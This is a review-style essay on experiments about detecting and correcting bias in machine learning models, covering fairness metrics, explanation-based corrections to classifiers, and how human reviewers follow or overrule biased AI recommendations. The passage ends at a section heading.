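*My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues, 2023) reports online experiments in which more than 1,500 people chose between two automated investors. One had produced equal returns for men and women, and the other had produced higher returns but favoured one sex. Women valued fairness more than men did, whether the bias hurt women or men. The way the researchers presented past returns also affected which investor people chose, and Gaba and colleagues concluded that visual design substantially affects trust.

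This is useful evidence that the way a model is displayed affects how people judge it. But a choice between investors doesn't show whether someone understood the chart. Suppose the fair investor earns 5 percent for everyone, and the biased one earns 9 percent for men and 6 percent for women. A woman who picks the biased investor may have missed the bias, or she may have seen it and preferred the extra percentage point. If a new chart makes more people pick the fair investor, it might have made the gap easier to see or merely made it look more alarming.

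Trust is an even worse measure of understanding when the model is biased. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, found an inverse relationship between comprehension and trust for visual explanations of biased models. This makes sense, because people who understand that a model is biased have a reason to trust it less. A tool builder who chooses the display users trust most could therefore choose the one that makes the bias hardest to notice.

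### Choosing which metric to display

Someone has to choose what a bias display measures before it can be useful. In the think-aloud study in *Towards Responsible AI*, eight loan officers and nine data scientists from an Italian bank each spent an hour with FairHIL, a prototype for investigating the fairness of loan decisions. Five of the loan officers had trouble with the idea of a target (the outcome the model predicts), and four had trouble with sensitive features. They often took both terms to mean any feature that mattered to the decision. The data scientists were unsure about the fairness metrics and asked how to calculate them and which to use.

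The researchers deliberately did not measure success, because they regarded fairness as subjective. That is a good reason not to grade anyone's opinion of whether a loan decision is fair, but they could still have tested whether participants read the charts correctly, which is not subjective. All the participants called FairHIL's causal graph intuitive, but this reveals little about whether they understood it, because such impressions matched test results badly for the similar graph in FairAware. One loan officer said that the graph confirmed a belief about the importance of age, but a misreading could also have seemed to confirm a mistaken belief.

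In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) studied the choice of metrics in more depth. They recruited 30 people without AI expertise and analysed the decisions of the 26 who judged a credit model by its outcomes. In sessions of nearly two hours, participants decided which features to check for unfairness, which metric to use for each, and how large a gap they would tolerate. They considered six features on average, including some that the law does not protect, such as whether the applicant had a telephone.

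Participants made 128 pairings of a feature with a metric. They chose counterfactual fairness 31 times, a metric of their own design 28 times and equal opportunity 20 times. Nobody chose demographic parity, the goal behind the DPR that Taka and colleagues showed their participants. A chart of the DPR may therefore be easy to read and still not show what its viewers care about. However, the tool described each metric's strengths and weaknesses, and different wording might have led people to choose differently.

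These choices may also rest on misunderstandings, since the researchers did not test comprehension. Nine participants said the metrics took considerable time and effort to understand. One participant combined counterfactual fairness with consistency and thought achieving one would also achieve the other, but a model can be counterfactually fair without being consistent. For example, one that ignores sex will give a woman the same decision if the lender changes only her recorded sex, yet it can still accept her and reject an almost identical woman whose score falls on the other side of the threshold.

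The tolerances were very strict. For foreign workers, participants who chose equalised odds, which compares both true and false positive rates, would accept an average gap of only 3.2 percent. Yet participants saw results for just 200 loan applicants. Suppose a model accepts 70 percent of applicants from each of two groups in the long run, and is tested on 100 people from each. The measured rates would differ by more than 3.2 points about six times in ten, so a person who applied that limit would usually reject a fair model. Equalised odds makes chance gaps larger because it divides people into even smaller groups. Luo, Nakao and colleagues present the strict limits as evidence of high expectations. That may be right, but participants could equally have not realised how much such figures vary by chance.

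### Knowing what would fix the gap

None of these experiments tested whether people could choose an effective remedy. FairAware's third task came closest, since participants had to identify other attributes that might have influenced the bias they had found. Only ten of the 70 participants used the causal graph designed for this purpose, and Verheyden and colleagues do not report how many named a correct attribute. The experiment with Silva also did not include any repair.

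In FairAware, identifying the source of the bias would not have been enough to choose a remedy. Women in the invented data get lower scores because their records list fewer skills, and the dashboard would look the same whether real women had left those skills off their applications or had lacked access to training. In the first case, the employer could ask better questions. In the second, it would have to offer training or reconsider the requirements.

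Leaving features such as gender out of a model's training data may be a poor remedy for bias, though it is the one that comes most readily to mind. When Luo, Ghanta and colleagues asked people to write their own fairness criteria, nine of the 18 specified that the lender should leave out certain features, such as gender. One of them wondered why a lender should collect such information at all. People can reasonably hold that using gender is wrong in itself, whatever the effect. But removing it from FairAware would not narrow the gap in job suggestions between men and women, because the algorithm scores candidates only on their skills. Women would get just as few suggestions, and the dashboard could no longer show the gap.

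## Experiments on correcting a classifier through its explanations

A chart of group outcomes can show that a model rejects more women, but not which features lead it to do so. An explanation shows what the model relies on. It may be a heatmap of the pixels that affected the prediction for a photograph, highlighted words for a document, or a list of features with weights for a loan application. A user who sees the model relying on something irrelevant can mark it, and the software then changes the model to rely on that feature less. These methods start from an explanation of the trained model, whereas D-BIAS has users edit a causal graph of the data.

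The experiments usually try to stop a classifier from relying on a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to it. For example, a model that reads X-rays might learn to recognise the tag of a hospital that treats sicker patients. Removing such a feature can also reduce disparities between groups if it is a protected attribute or a proxy for one, but many of the experiments measure only accuracy.

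### Penalising reliance on a marked feature

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built the correction into training. The user fills in a table, A, with a row for each training case and a column for each feature, which in an image means each pixel. Aₙⱼ is 1 if feature j should not matter for case n, and 0 otherwise. The learning algorithm then minimises this loss:

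L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ × ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers, where yₙₖ is 1 if case n belongs to category k and 0 if not, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives to that category. The second term is new. Its derivative measures how much the model's log probabilities would change if feature j changed slightly, and the table A limits the penalty to marked features. The third term discourages large parameters θᵢ, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the last two terms.

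Suppose a logistic model with two categories gives a case a 90 percent probability of belonging to one of them, and a marked feature has a weight of 2. The derivative is 2 × (1 − 2 × 0.9) = −1.6, so the feature adds the square of this, 2.56, to the second sum. If training cuts the weight to 0.5 and other features keep the probability at 90 percent, the feature adds only 0.16.

Ross and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square depended on the digit, so a model could identify the digit from the square. In the test images, the shade was random. The model reached 99.6 percent accuracy in training but only 55 percent on the test, compared with 96 percent for the same type of model on ordinary digits. Penalising the model for relying on the squares restored test accuracy to the level for ordinary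 digits.

The researchers had planted the squares and marked them on every training image, so the experiment shows that the penalty works when the marks are perfect. It did not test marks made by participants, who might miss a square or mark part of a digit by mistake.

The experiment also shows that the accuracy on the screen can mislead anyone judging a correction. Developers normally set a value like λ₁ by trying several and keeping the one that does best on validation data. If those data contain the same spurious feature, a model that exploits it will score well, and a good correction will appear to make the model worse. Ross and colleagues therefore recommend choosing λ₁ so that the first two terms are of similar size.

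### Adding counterexamples

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed a method called CAIPI that changes the training data instead of the loss, so it works with any type of classifier. Each round has four steps:

1. The software picks an unlabelled case, usually one the model is unsure about.
2. It displays the model's prediction and the few words, pixels or features that contributed most to it.
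3. If the prediction is wrong, the user corrects the label. If the prediction is right but the explanation includes something irrelevant, the user marks that part.
4. For each marked feature, the software makes copies of the case with the same label but a different value for that feature. It adds them to the training data and retrains the model.

For example, a hiring model might correctly accept an applicant but list golf among the reasons. The software would add copies of her record with golf removed, also labelled as accepted, which would weaken the link between golf and acceptance.

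Teso and Kersting tried the fourth step on pictures of clothing with planted squares like those in the digit experiment. Test accuracy was 48 percent with no correction and 82 percent with one counterexample for each training image. Ross and colleagues' penalty reached 85 percent, and CAIPI exceeded that with more counterexamples. In another test, corrections steered a classifier that puts most of its weight on a few features but had little effect on one that spreads its weight over many.

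A program made all these corrections, which Teso and Kersting assumed were correct and complete. Their only human participants were 17 students, who watched a model learn over five rounds and could not correct it. The students already knew the right rule, that an image is positive if its two top corners are white. Without explanations, 35 percent believed that the model had learned this rule. The figure was 65 percent when the explanations settled on the two corners and 12 percent when they did not, although the model's predictions were the same in all three cases. People can evidently use an explanation to check for a rule they already know.

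#### Applying counterexamples to a protected attribute

*FairCaipi* (Heidrich, Slany and colleagues, 2023) adapted CAIPI to reduce gender bias in German credit data. It treats an explanation as biased if being female contributed to a rejection or being male contributed to an acceptance. It then adds an otherwise identical applicant of the other sex with the same label.

A program simulated the feedback by applying this definition of bias for 100 rounds, correcting the label in about 35 of them and the explanation in about 30. The table compares the result with the original model and with reweighing, which changes how much each training case counts.

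| | Original model | FairCAIPI | Reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in acceptance rates | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| EOD | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| AOD | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Gap in false positive rates | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Accuracy | 73% | 76% | 72% |

FairCAIPI narrowed every gap without losing accuracy, and it beat reweighing on every measure except acceptance rates, which reweighing targets. But the 100 rounds also gave the model 100 more labelled cases. Heidrich and colleagues do not report results for a model that received those labels without the counterexamples, so the extra data may explain some of the improvement.

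The test set was also small, with 300 applicants. If 31 percent of them were women, as in the full data, the gap in acceptance rates would have a standard error of nearly five percentage points, about as large as the improvement. The error in a comparison on the same applicants would be somewhat smaller. Heidrich and colleagues also list the best value each metric reached in any round, such as an EOD below 0.001, but the lowest of 100 fluctuating values tends to look good by chance.

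Because each counterexample keeps its label, correcting a biased rejection of a woman adds a rejected man to the data. This weakens the link between sex and credit risk but adds no examples of accepted women, which come only from correcting men's acceptances. The share of good credit risks the model correctly identified rose overall from 89 to 92 percent, but the results do not show how much of that gain went to women.

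#### Directing attention in photographs

Results with photographs are less encouraging. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2026) tested the penalty, the counterexamples and a combination of the two on a model that classifies people as male or female. It simulated the user with outlines of the person in each picture, treating everything outside them as irrelevant. Only two of the 22 versions were more accurate than the original model, both by less than one percentage point.

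In the version whose heatmaps matched the outlines best, the overlap score rose from 0.32 to 0.50, where 1 is a perfect match, but accuracy fell from 75 to 66 percent. Women's share of the errors fell slightly, from 53.8 to 52.0 percent, which counts as an improvement in balance. It fell because errors rose for both groups, but more for men than for women. By these figures, errors per 1,000 photographs rose from about 117 to 163 for men and from about 137 to 176 for women.

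### Corrections made by people

Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, had online workers make the corrections. Their text classifiers first turn a document into 30 numbers, each of which responds to certain short phrases, and then combine the numbers into a prediction. The researchers call these numbers features. The software draws a word cloud for each one from the phrases that activate it most, and ten workers say which category the cloud fits, if any. If the majority answer differs from the way the model uses the feature, the software disables it:

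p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b)

Here f contains the 30 features, W contains their weights for each category, and b contains a constant for each category. Softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities, p. Q starts as a grid of ones with the same shape as W, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Changing a feature's column in Q to zeros therefore removes that feature's influence. The software then retrains the final layer on the original data.

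A first experiment on restaurant reviews showed that the workers' judgements were informative. Disabling the ten features they rated highest made the model much worse, while disabling the ten they rated lowest made it slightly better. With reviews of four types of product, however, disabling the lowest-rated features made the model slightly worse.

The experiments on gender bias had mixed results. One model classified short biographies as those of surgeons or nurses, and it often misclassified female surgeons and male nurses. Based on workers' answers, the software disabled an average of about 11 of the 30 features across three training runs. A measure of the difference between the sexes in false positive rates fell from 0.250 to 0.163, and the same measure for false negative rates fell from 0.338 to 0.149.

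The other model detected abusive language and tended to label harmless texts about women as abusive. After 12 features were disabled based on workers' answers, the gender bias rose, both on test data from the same source and on a separate dataset. Many of the remaining features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible", which workers had reasonably judged relevant to abuse.

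Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues then asked one annotator to disable every feature with prominent gendered terms, whatever else the feature detected. In the biographies, this reduced bias further and lowered the F1 score from 0.950 to 0.933. For abusive language, the annotator disabled 18 of the 30 features, which reduced bias on three of the four measures and left the fourth about the same. The F1 score fell by 4 percent on the original data and 1 percent on the separate dataset.

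The success therefore depended on a rule that the researchers supplied after they had seen where the workers' choices fell short. The original instructions had already told workers not to use gendered terms as evidence for either category. The experiment shows that people can correct a model when someone tells them what to look for. It does not test whether the workers would have identified gender as the problem themselves, and they never saw a chart of how the model treated men and women.

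An experiment without a protected attribute gives the best evidence that such corrections carry over to other data. A model trained to separate online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity had learned the names of frequent posters. Researchers disabled about 14 features based on workers' answers. The F1 score fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on posts from the same source but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages from elsewhere. Word clouds made names such as "Keith" and "Schneider" easy to recognise as irrelevant. Reviewing larger models would take far more work, since a standard version of the language model BERT has 768 features at the corresponding stage.

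In *DASH* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2022), the user looks for a visual factor that biases an image classifier, has an image translation model generate pictures that break the pattern, and retrains the classifier with them. For instance, if nearly all the training pictures of camels showed deserts, the user might generate camels on grass. These pictures serve the same purpose as CAIPI's counterexamples, but the user has to identify a factor shared by many images instead of marking part of one.

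DASH displays heatmaps and groups similar images together. It also compares two trained classifiers, showing which images went from wrong to right and which from right to wrong. This is useful because overall accuracy can hide new mistakes. Kwon and colleagues evaluated the tool with measurements and a qualitative study of ten people. Such a study can show whether users find the process helpful, but ten people are too few to estimate how often users would pick the right factor.

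### Finding a feature that nobody suspects

A user has to find a spurious feature before marking it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people who don't know what to look for. They planted a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in images of one category. For example, they put a hospital tag on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They then confirmed that the trained model depended on the planted feature by adding it to images the model had assigned to other categories. The prediction had to switch to the linked category more than 85 percent of the time.

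Adebayo and colleagues knew which feature they had planted, so they could compare each heatmap with an ideal one that highlighted only that feature. They used a similarity score on which 1 means identical and 0.2 to 0.4 means weakly similar. For the hand X-rays, four heatmap methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 when the planted feature was a tag, but only 0.13 to 0.21 when it was a blur. Heatmaps can therefore expose a distinct object but are poor at exposing a quality of the whole background.

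Even the good result for the tag requires the user to open an image that contains one, since other images have no tag to highlight. Heatmaps also tended to highlight the tag for models that did not rely on it, so a user who trusted them would correct a fault that didn't exist.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate models that identify dog breeds. The scale ran from 1 (would "definitely not" recommend the model for use) to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one randomly chosen group, but not the other, about possible spurious features. The table gives the median ratings, where "spurious" means a model that relied on a planted feature.

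| Explanation | Not told: normal model | Not told: spurious model | Told: normal model | Told: spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective for people who had not been told about the spurious signal. That is fair if success means rejecting the model, because the median rating never fell below the midpoint of the scale. But heatmaps and concept scores seem to have made people hesitate, because people who saw them rated the spurious model a point lower than the normal one, while people with no explanation rated both the same.

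Small differences in these medians call for caution because the spurious model scored a point higher than the normal one even among people who knew about possible spurious features but saw no explanation of either model.

The only clear rejection came from informed people who saw concept scores. These scores come from TCAV, a method that uses example images someone supplies to measure how strongly a category depends on a concept, such as stripes. TCAV can confirm a suspicion, but it does not test concepts nobody thought to include. Participants in Dodge and colleagues' experiment had a similar advantage, since one explanation stated outright that a different race would have changed the prediction.

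Vague distrust of a model is also not enough to correct it. A user can refuse to deploy the model on that basis, but the penalty and the counterexamples both require the user to mark a particular feature.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more hopefully, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious features. It proposes a way to measure this effectiveness and compare it across different types of explanation. The two positions are compatible if explanations contain traces of a spurious feature that people fail to notice. In that case, software that compares explanations might detect a feature that a person looking at a heatmap would miss. A score for an explanation method still cannot replace a test of whether users find the feature and correct it.

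### When the model switches to another feature

Even a correct mark indicates only what the learning algorithm should avoid. Ross and colleagues showed this with small coloured images that a model could classify by either of two rules. In one category, the four corner pixels had the same colour and the three pixels in the top middle all had different colours. In the other category, neither was true. Without a penalty, the model always learned the corner rule. When the researchers penalised it for using the corners, it switched to the top-middle rule.

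That switch was harmless because both rules were valid. In hiring or lending data, the model may instead switch to a proxy for the attribute being penalized. Suppose a model adds one point to an applicant's score for being male and one point for having attended a boys' school, and that nearly all the men in the data, but none of the women, attended such schools. A penalty on the use of sex can push the first weight to 0 while training raises the second to 2, leaving almost every score the same. The correction appears to have worked because sex is no longer in the explanation, but a chart of acceptance rates would show almost the same gap between men and women as before.

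Something similar may have happened with the abusive-language model in FIND. After workers disabled 12 features, retraining could have given more weight to the remaining features that combined abuse with gender. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would account for the rise in bias. In Satriani and colleagues' experiment, the outlines included people's clothes, so a model that stopped using the background could still rely on stereotypes about clothing.

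Ross and colleagues also used the switching effect to search for better models. Their software trains a model, penalises reliance on the features that model used most, trains another and repeats, so that an expert can choose among models that use different features. With the digit images, one repetition was enough to recover normal test accuracy, although nobody had marked the grey squares. But by the last repetition, some models had begun to use the squares again. The method offers alternatives to a user who doesn't know what is wrong, but the user still has to recognise which model relies on acceptable features.

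A proxy for a protected attribute is hard to recognise because it often looks like an ordinary feature. Heidrich and colleagues therefore expect FairCAIPI to fail against indirect bias, where the protected attribute may not appear in the explanation. Their simulated user checked explanations only for sex, so it would have approved one that listed a boys' school.

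## Experiments on people reviewing biased recommendations

Removing a proxy from a classifier requires access to the classifier, which people reviewing its recommendations don't have. The model's bias therefore affects applicants unless reviewers catch the unfair recommendations one at a time.

One obstacle to human review is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal effects of naming this bias in the EU law that requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Reviewers who don't trust the machine can also fail, either by rejecting good advice or by rejecting bad advice only when it hurts people they favour.

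### Spotting unfair outputs or overruling more of everything

The number of unfair recommendations a reviewer stops is a poor measure of skill, because a reviewer who overrules more recommendations will stop more unfair ones, even by choosing at random. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe error detection as identifying inadequate behaviour and deciding whether to override it. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, provides separate measures of the two.

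Let H be the share of unfair recommendations that a reviewer overrules, and F the share of fair ones. The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The two measures are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The first, d′, measures how well a reviewer can tell unfair recommendations from fair ones, with 0 meaning no ability. The second, c, measures the reviewer's reluctance to overrule any recommendation. Suppose three reviewers each see 100 recommendations, ten of them unfair.

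| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair recommendations overruled | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Fair recommendations overruled | 9 of 90 | 28 of 90 | 9 of 90 |
| d′ | 0.76 | 0.75 | 1.53 |
| c | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.51 |

B stops twice as many unfair recommendations as A, but also makes 19 more needless changes and is no better at recognising unfairness. Only C recognises it better than A. A training course that turned A into B would seem successful if we counted only the unfair recommendations stopped.

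### Following biased advice

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest swings towards an AI's bias, from a hiring experiment at the University of Washington. In the experiment, 528 online participants screened résumés for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. Each screening showed five men: two white, two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and a fifth who was clearly unqualified. The researchers chose the other four résumés to be about equally good. Participants had four minutes to pick three people, so anyone who left out the unqualified man had to pick two from one group and one from the other.

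In the moderate conditions, the simulated AI favoured one group about as strongly as three real language models had favoured white candidates in a separate test. In the severe conditions, it recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table shows how often white candidates came out ahead for high-status jobs.

| Recommendation | AI favoured white candidates | Participants favoured white candidates |
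|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | – | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants favoured neither group when they had no advice or balanced advice. When the AI's recommendations favoured one group, participants' choices shifted toward that group. The results for low-status jobs were similar. Under severe bias, white candidates came out ahead in 85 percent of screenings when the recommendations favoured them and in 14 percent when the recommendations favoured the other group.

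These percentages are based on which group got two of the three places, so they exaggerate the gap in acceptance rates. When the AI recommended only white candidates for high-status jobs, participants accepted about 95 percent of the qualified white candidates and 55 percent of the other qualified candidates. That is a DPR of 0.58, compared with 0.99 without advice. The DPR could not fall below 0.5, because participants had to accept at least one qualified person from each group.

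The experiment clearly shows that a model's bias can pass through a human reviewer, but it is weaker evidence of automation bias in the strict sense. The qualified candidates were about equally good, so no recommendation was wrong, and a reviewer might have used the advice only to break a tie. Each participant also saw severe bias only once. A fair tool that picked two of the four qualified candidates at random would pick two from the same group a third of the time, so one such recommendation gives little reason for suspicion. The researchers had told participants that the study was about whether AI recommendations matched human ones and saved time.

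The analysis leaves out about a third of the 2,300 screenings, some because the participant picked the unqualified candidate and others because an error changed how often the AI recommended each group. The error did not affect the severe conditions, which produced the largest shifts.

Discounting the AI's recommendations did not reliably protect participants from its bias. Those who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by 4 percent on average when severe bias matched racial stereotypes, but by 49 percent when it contradicted them. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that reviewers' own accounts are a poor guide to whether they rely on a tool.

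Some participants in Wilson and colleagues' study began with an implicit association test, which times how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status and resembles exercises used in workplace bias training. Taking the test first raised the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job by up to 13 percent, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The overall effect depended on the status of the job, and the researchers do not report that it depended on the AI's bias. The test may therefore have changed which candidates people preferred without making them better at recognising biased advice.

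### A weak influence that still changes outcomes

Professionals with money at stake followed an AI much less closely. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024).

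The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. The applicants spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. They also played a lending game in which each received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to give back. The professionals then made 12 choices, each between two applicants. Those in human resources earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums, and those in banking earned whatever their borrower had returned.

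About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "generic" AI, trained on data that included gender and nationality. This AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest had advice from a "fair" AI trained without those two features. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

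Participants followed both AIs equally, so the warning made no detectable difference. If the task is to distinguish a discriminatory system from a fair one, H equals F and d′ is 0. But these participants already knew which system they had, so they had not failed to detect anything. They may have had other reasons not to act on the warning. The generic AI was about seven percentage points more accurate in the researchers' tests, and most participants would have earned more by following either AI than by choosing for themselves. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. Signal detection measures what reviewers do with unfair advice, so a low d′ can mean that they missed the unfairness or accepted it.

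Participants gave little weight to either AI's advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

Yet this weak influence was enough to reverse the direction of discrimination. Professionals who decided alone favoured women over comparable men. With the generic AI, they favoured men, and their choices also disadvantaged Italians. Suppose reviewers would choose men and women equally often without advice, and a biased AI leads them to choose the man in 55 percent of mixed pairs. Women then get 45 places for every 55 given to men, a DPR of 0.82. The reviewers still reject the AI's choice almost half the time, so a high rate of overruling does not prove that review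 removes bias.

The same experiment contains evidence in favour of changing the model. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared and neither sex had a detectable advantage, but bias by nationality remained. The researchers had first tried mitigation algorithms from AI Fairness 360, but could not reach satisfactory fairness on gender and nationality together, so they deleted both features. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

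The 90 and 55 percent figures from Washington and the Joint Research Centre are easier to reconcile than they first appear. Wilson and colleagues' participants chose among nearly equal candidates and had nothing to gain by choosing carefully. Gaudeul and colleagues' participants saw applicants who differed in age, education, income and interview score, and had their own ideas about which of these predicted success. In both experiments, the final decisions moved towards the group the AI favoured.

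### Overruling that depends on who benefits

A fair model can still lead to unfair decisions if reviewers overrule it more often for one group than another. Suppose a model accepts 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. If a reviewer reverses five of the men's acceptances and 15 of the women's, the DPR falls from 1 to 0.78, even though the reviewer changed only 10 percent of the model's decisions. Gaube and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Green and Chen as evidence that human oversight can introduce errors and biases of its own.

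Gaudeul and colleagues could look for such a pattern because they had asked participants, before they made any choices, which applicants they preferred and how much each characteristic mattered. German and Italian participants tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. People who said they preferred a group chose it more often, with or without an AI, and even when a fair AI had given gender and nationality no weight.

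The strength of that relationship was about the same in all three conditions. Earlier research had raised the concern that a prejudiced reviewer could use an unbiased recommendation as a baseline and discriminate more precisely, but the professionals did not do this. Their preferences seem to have influenced their decisions alongside the AI's advice, so the fair AI neither reduced nor increased the effect of prejudice. Participants also asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI, which the experiment had not provided.

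### Harsh errors that reviewers leave in place

Reviewers may also treat an error differently depending on its direction. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. A checklist stated which of the five answers were correct, so teachers could work out the right mark, which was either 8 or 2. About half the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark of 5, and the others that an algorithm had. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

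The table shows how far, on average, the teachers' marks were from the correct mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be off by three points.

| Original mark | Right mark | Average error, "colleague" label | Average error, "algorithm" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too generous | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected harsh marks less when they believed an algorithm had assigned them. Goulas and colleagues report that this made the remaining error 22 percent larger. That figure corresponds to a difference of 0.30 points, estimated with a regression that adjusts for factors such as the teacher's subject, experience and usual leniency. The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14 percent.

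For generous marks, the label made no significant difference. The estimate was imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.63 points less error under the algorithm label to 0.41 points more. This result alone could not rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, but a combined analysis found that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and generous marks.

Goulas and colleagues' "grading fairness gap" measures how far a grade is from the correct one, not a disparity between groups, and their experiment had no groups of students. The experiment is indirectly relevant to bias because a classifier that rejects too many qualified women makes harsh errors about them. If recruiters are as reluctant as these teachers to reverse a machine's harsh decisions, more of those rejections will stand.

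Most of the remaining error came from showing teachers a wrong mark before they chose their own, and a smaller part came from labelling that mark as an algorithm's. Even with a checklist that made the correct mark clear, teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh mark left almost half of the three-point error in place. The algorithm label added a fifth to a third of a point to the error they left.

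Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers saw harshness as a sign of competence. In their analysis, the grader's perceived ability accounts for about 73 percent of the effect and its perceived responsibility for 47 percent. These add up to more than 100 percent, so the two explanations overlap. But teachers gave these ratings after choosing a mark, and they rated human graders as more able than the algorithm in both the harsh and the generous cases. That makes it hard to see how faith in the algorithm's ability could have caused the extra deference.

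The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, although the differences between subgroups are uncertain. Employers should not assume that staff who are comfortable with AI will review its recommendations most carefully.

### Failing to notice that a system is unreliable

Catching a wrong answer and noticing that a system has become unreliable are separate abilities. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised trial, published in *npj Digital Medicine* that November, in which an AI helped 48 physicians classify heart sounds. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps from 90 percent to 60, 50 and finally 0, and the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to 58 percent.

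In the last block the AI was always wrong, and the physicians correctly went against it in more than half of the cases. Yet only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly. Many must have disagreed with the AI repeatedly without concluding that anything was wrong with it.

One common proposal for reducing automation bias is to have reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's answer. This did not improve the physicians' performance. In the last block, those who judged first were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. With so few physicians, a 13-point difference in one block is weak evidence that the technique does harm, but the trial does not suggest that it helps. The task tested a single diagnostic skill in a laboratory, 38 percent of the participants were still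 in training, and real systems seldom fail so abruptly.

Neely suggests that organisations plant known errors among the cases and measure how many their reviewers catch, which would give H. To tell reviewers who are good at spotting errors from those who simply overrule often, organisations would also need F, which they could find by tracking how often reviewers overrule recommendations known to be sound.

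A second medical experiment comes closer to testing group bias. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), an AI falsely sorted fictitious patients into those who were highly sensitive to a treatment and those who were not. Physicians treated a series of patients and saw results showing that the treatment worked equally well in both groups, but they still struggled to learn this. Recruiters and loan officers have less to learn from, since nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed. Gaudeul and colleagues' participants similarly complained that they lacked feedback on whether their own decisions and the AI's had been right.

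Even a reviewer who remembered every decision would need many cases to detect bias. The invented hiring model from earlier sections accepts 60 percent of men and 45 percent of women. Out of 20 applicants of each sex, it would be expected to accept 12 men and 9 women, a difference that chance could easily produce. A reviewer who kept count would need to see about 87 men and 87 women before the expected gap reached two standard errors. Someone who reviews a few files a week and keeps no count has almost no chance of discovering the gap.

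For this reason, Gaube and colleagues assign different problems to different people. A radiologist can correct a report on one patient as it appears. Checking whether a system treats groups equally resembles model adjustment, since it requires data from many decisions, collected over days or weeks, and someone with the power to retrain or redesign the system. A reviewer who sees only individual cases could still help by flagging suspicious ones, but cannot fairly be held responsible for a disparity that no single case reveals.

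### Showing reviewers the AI's bias

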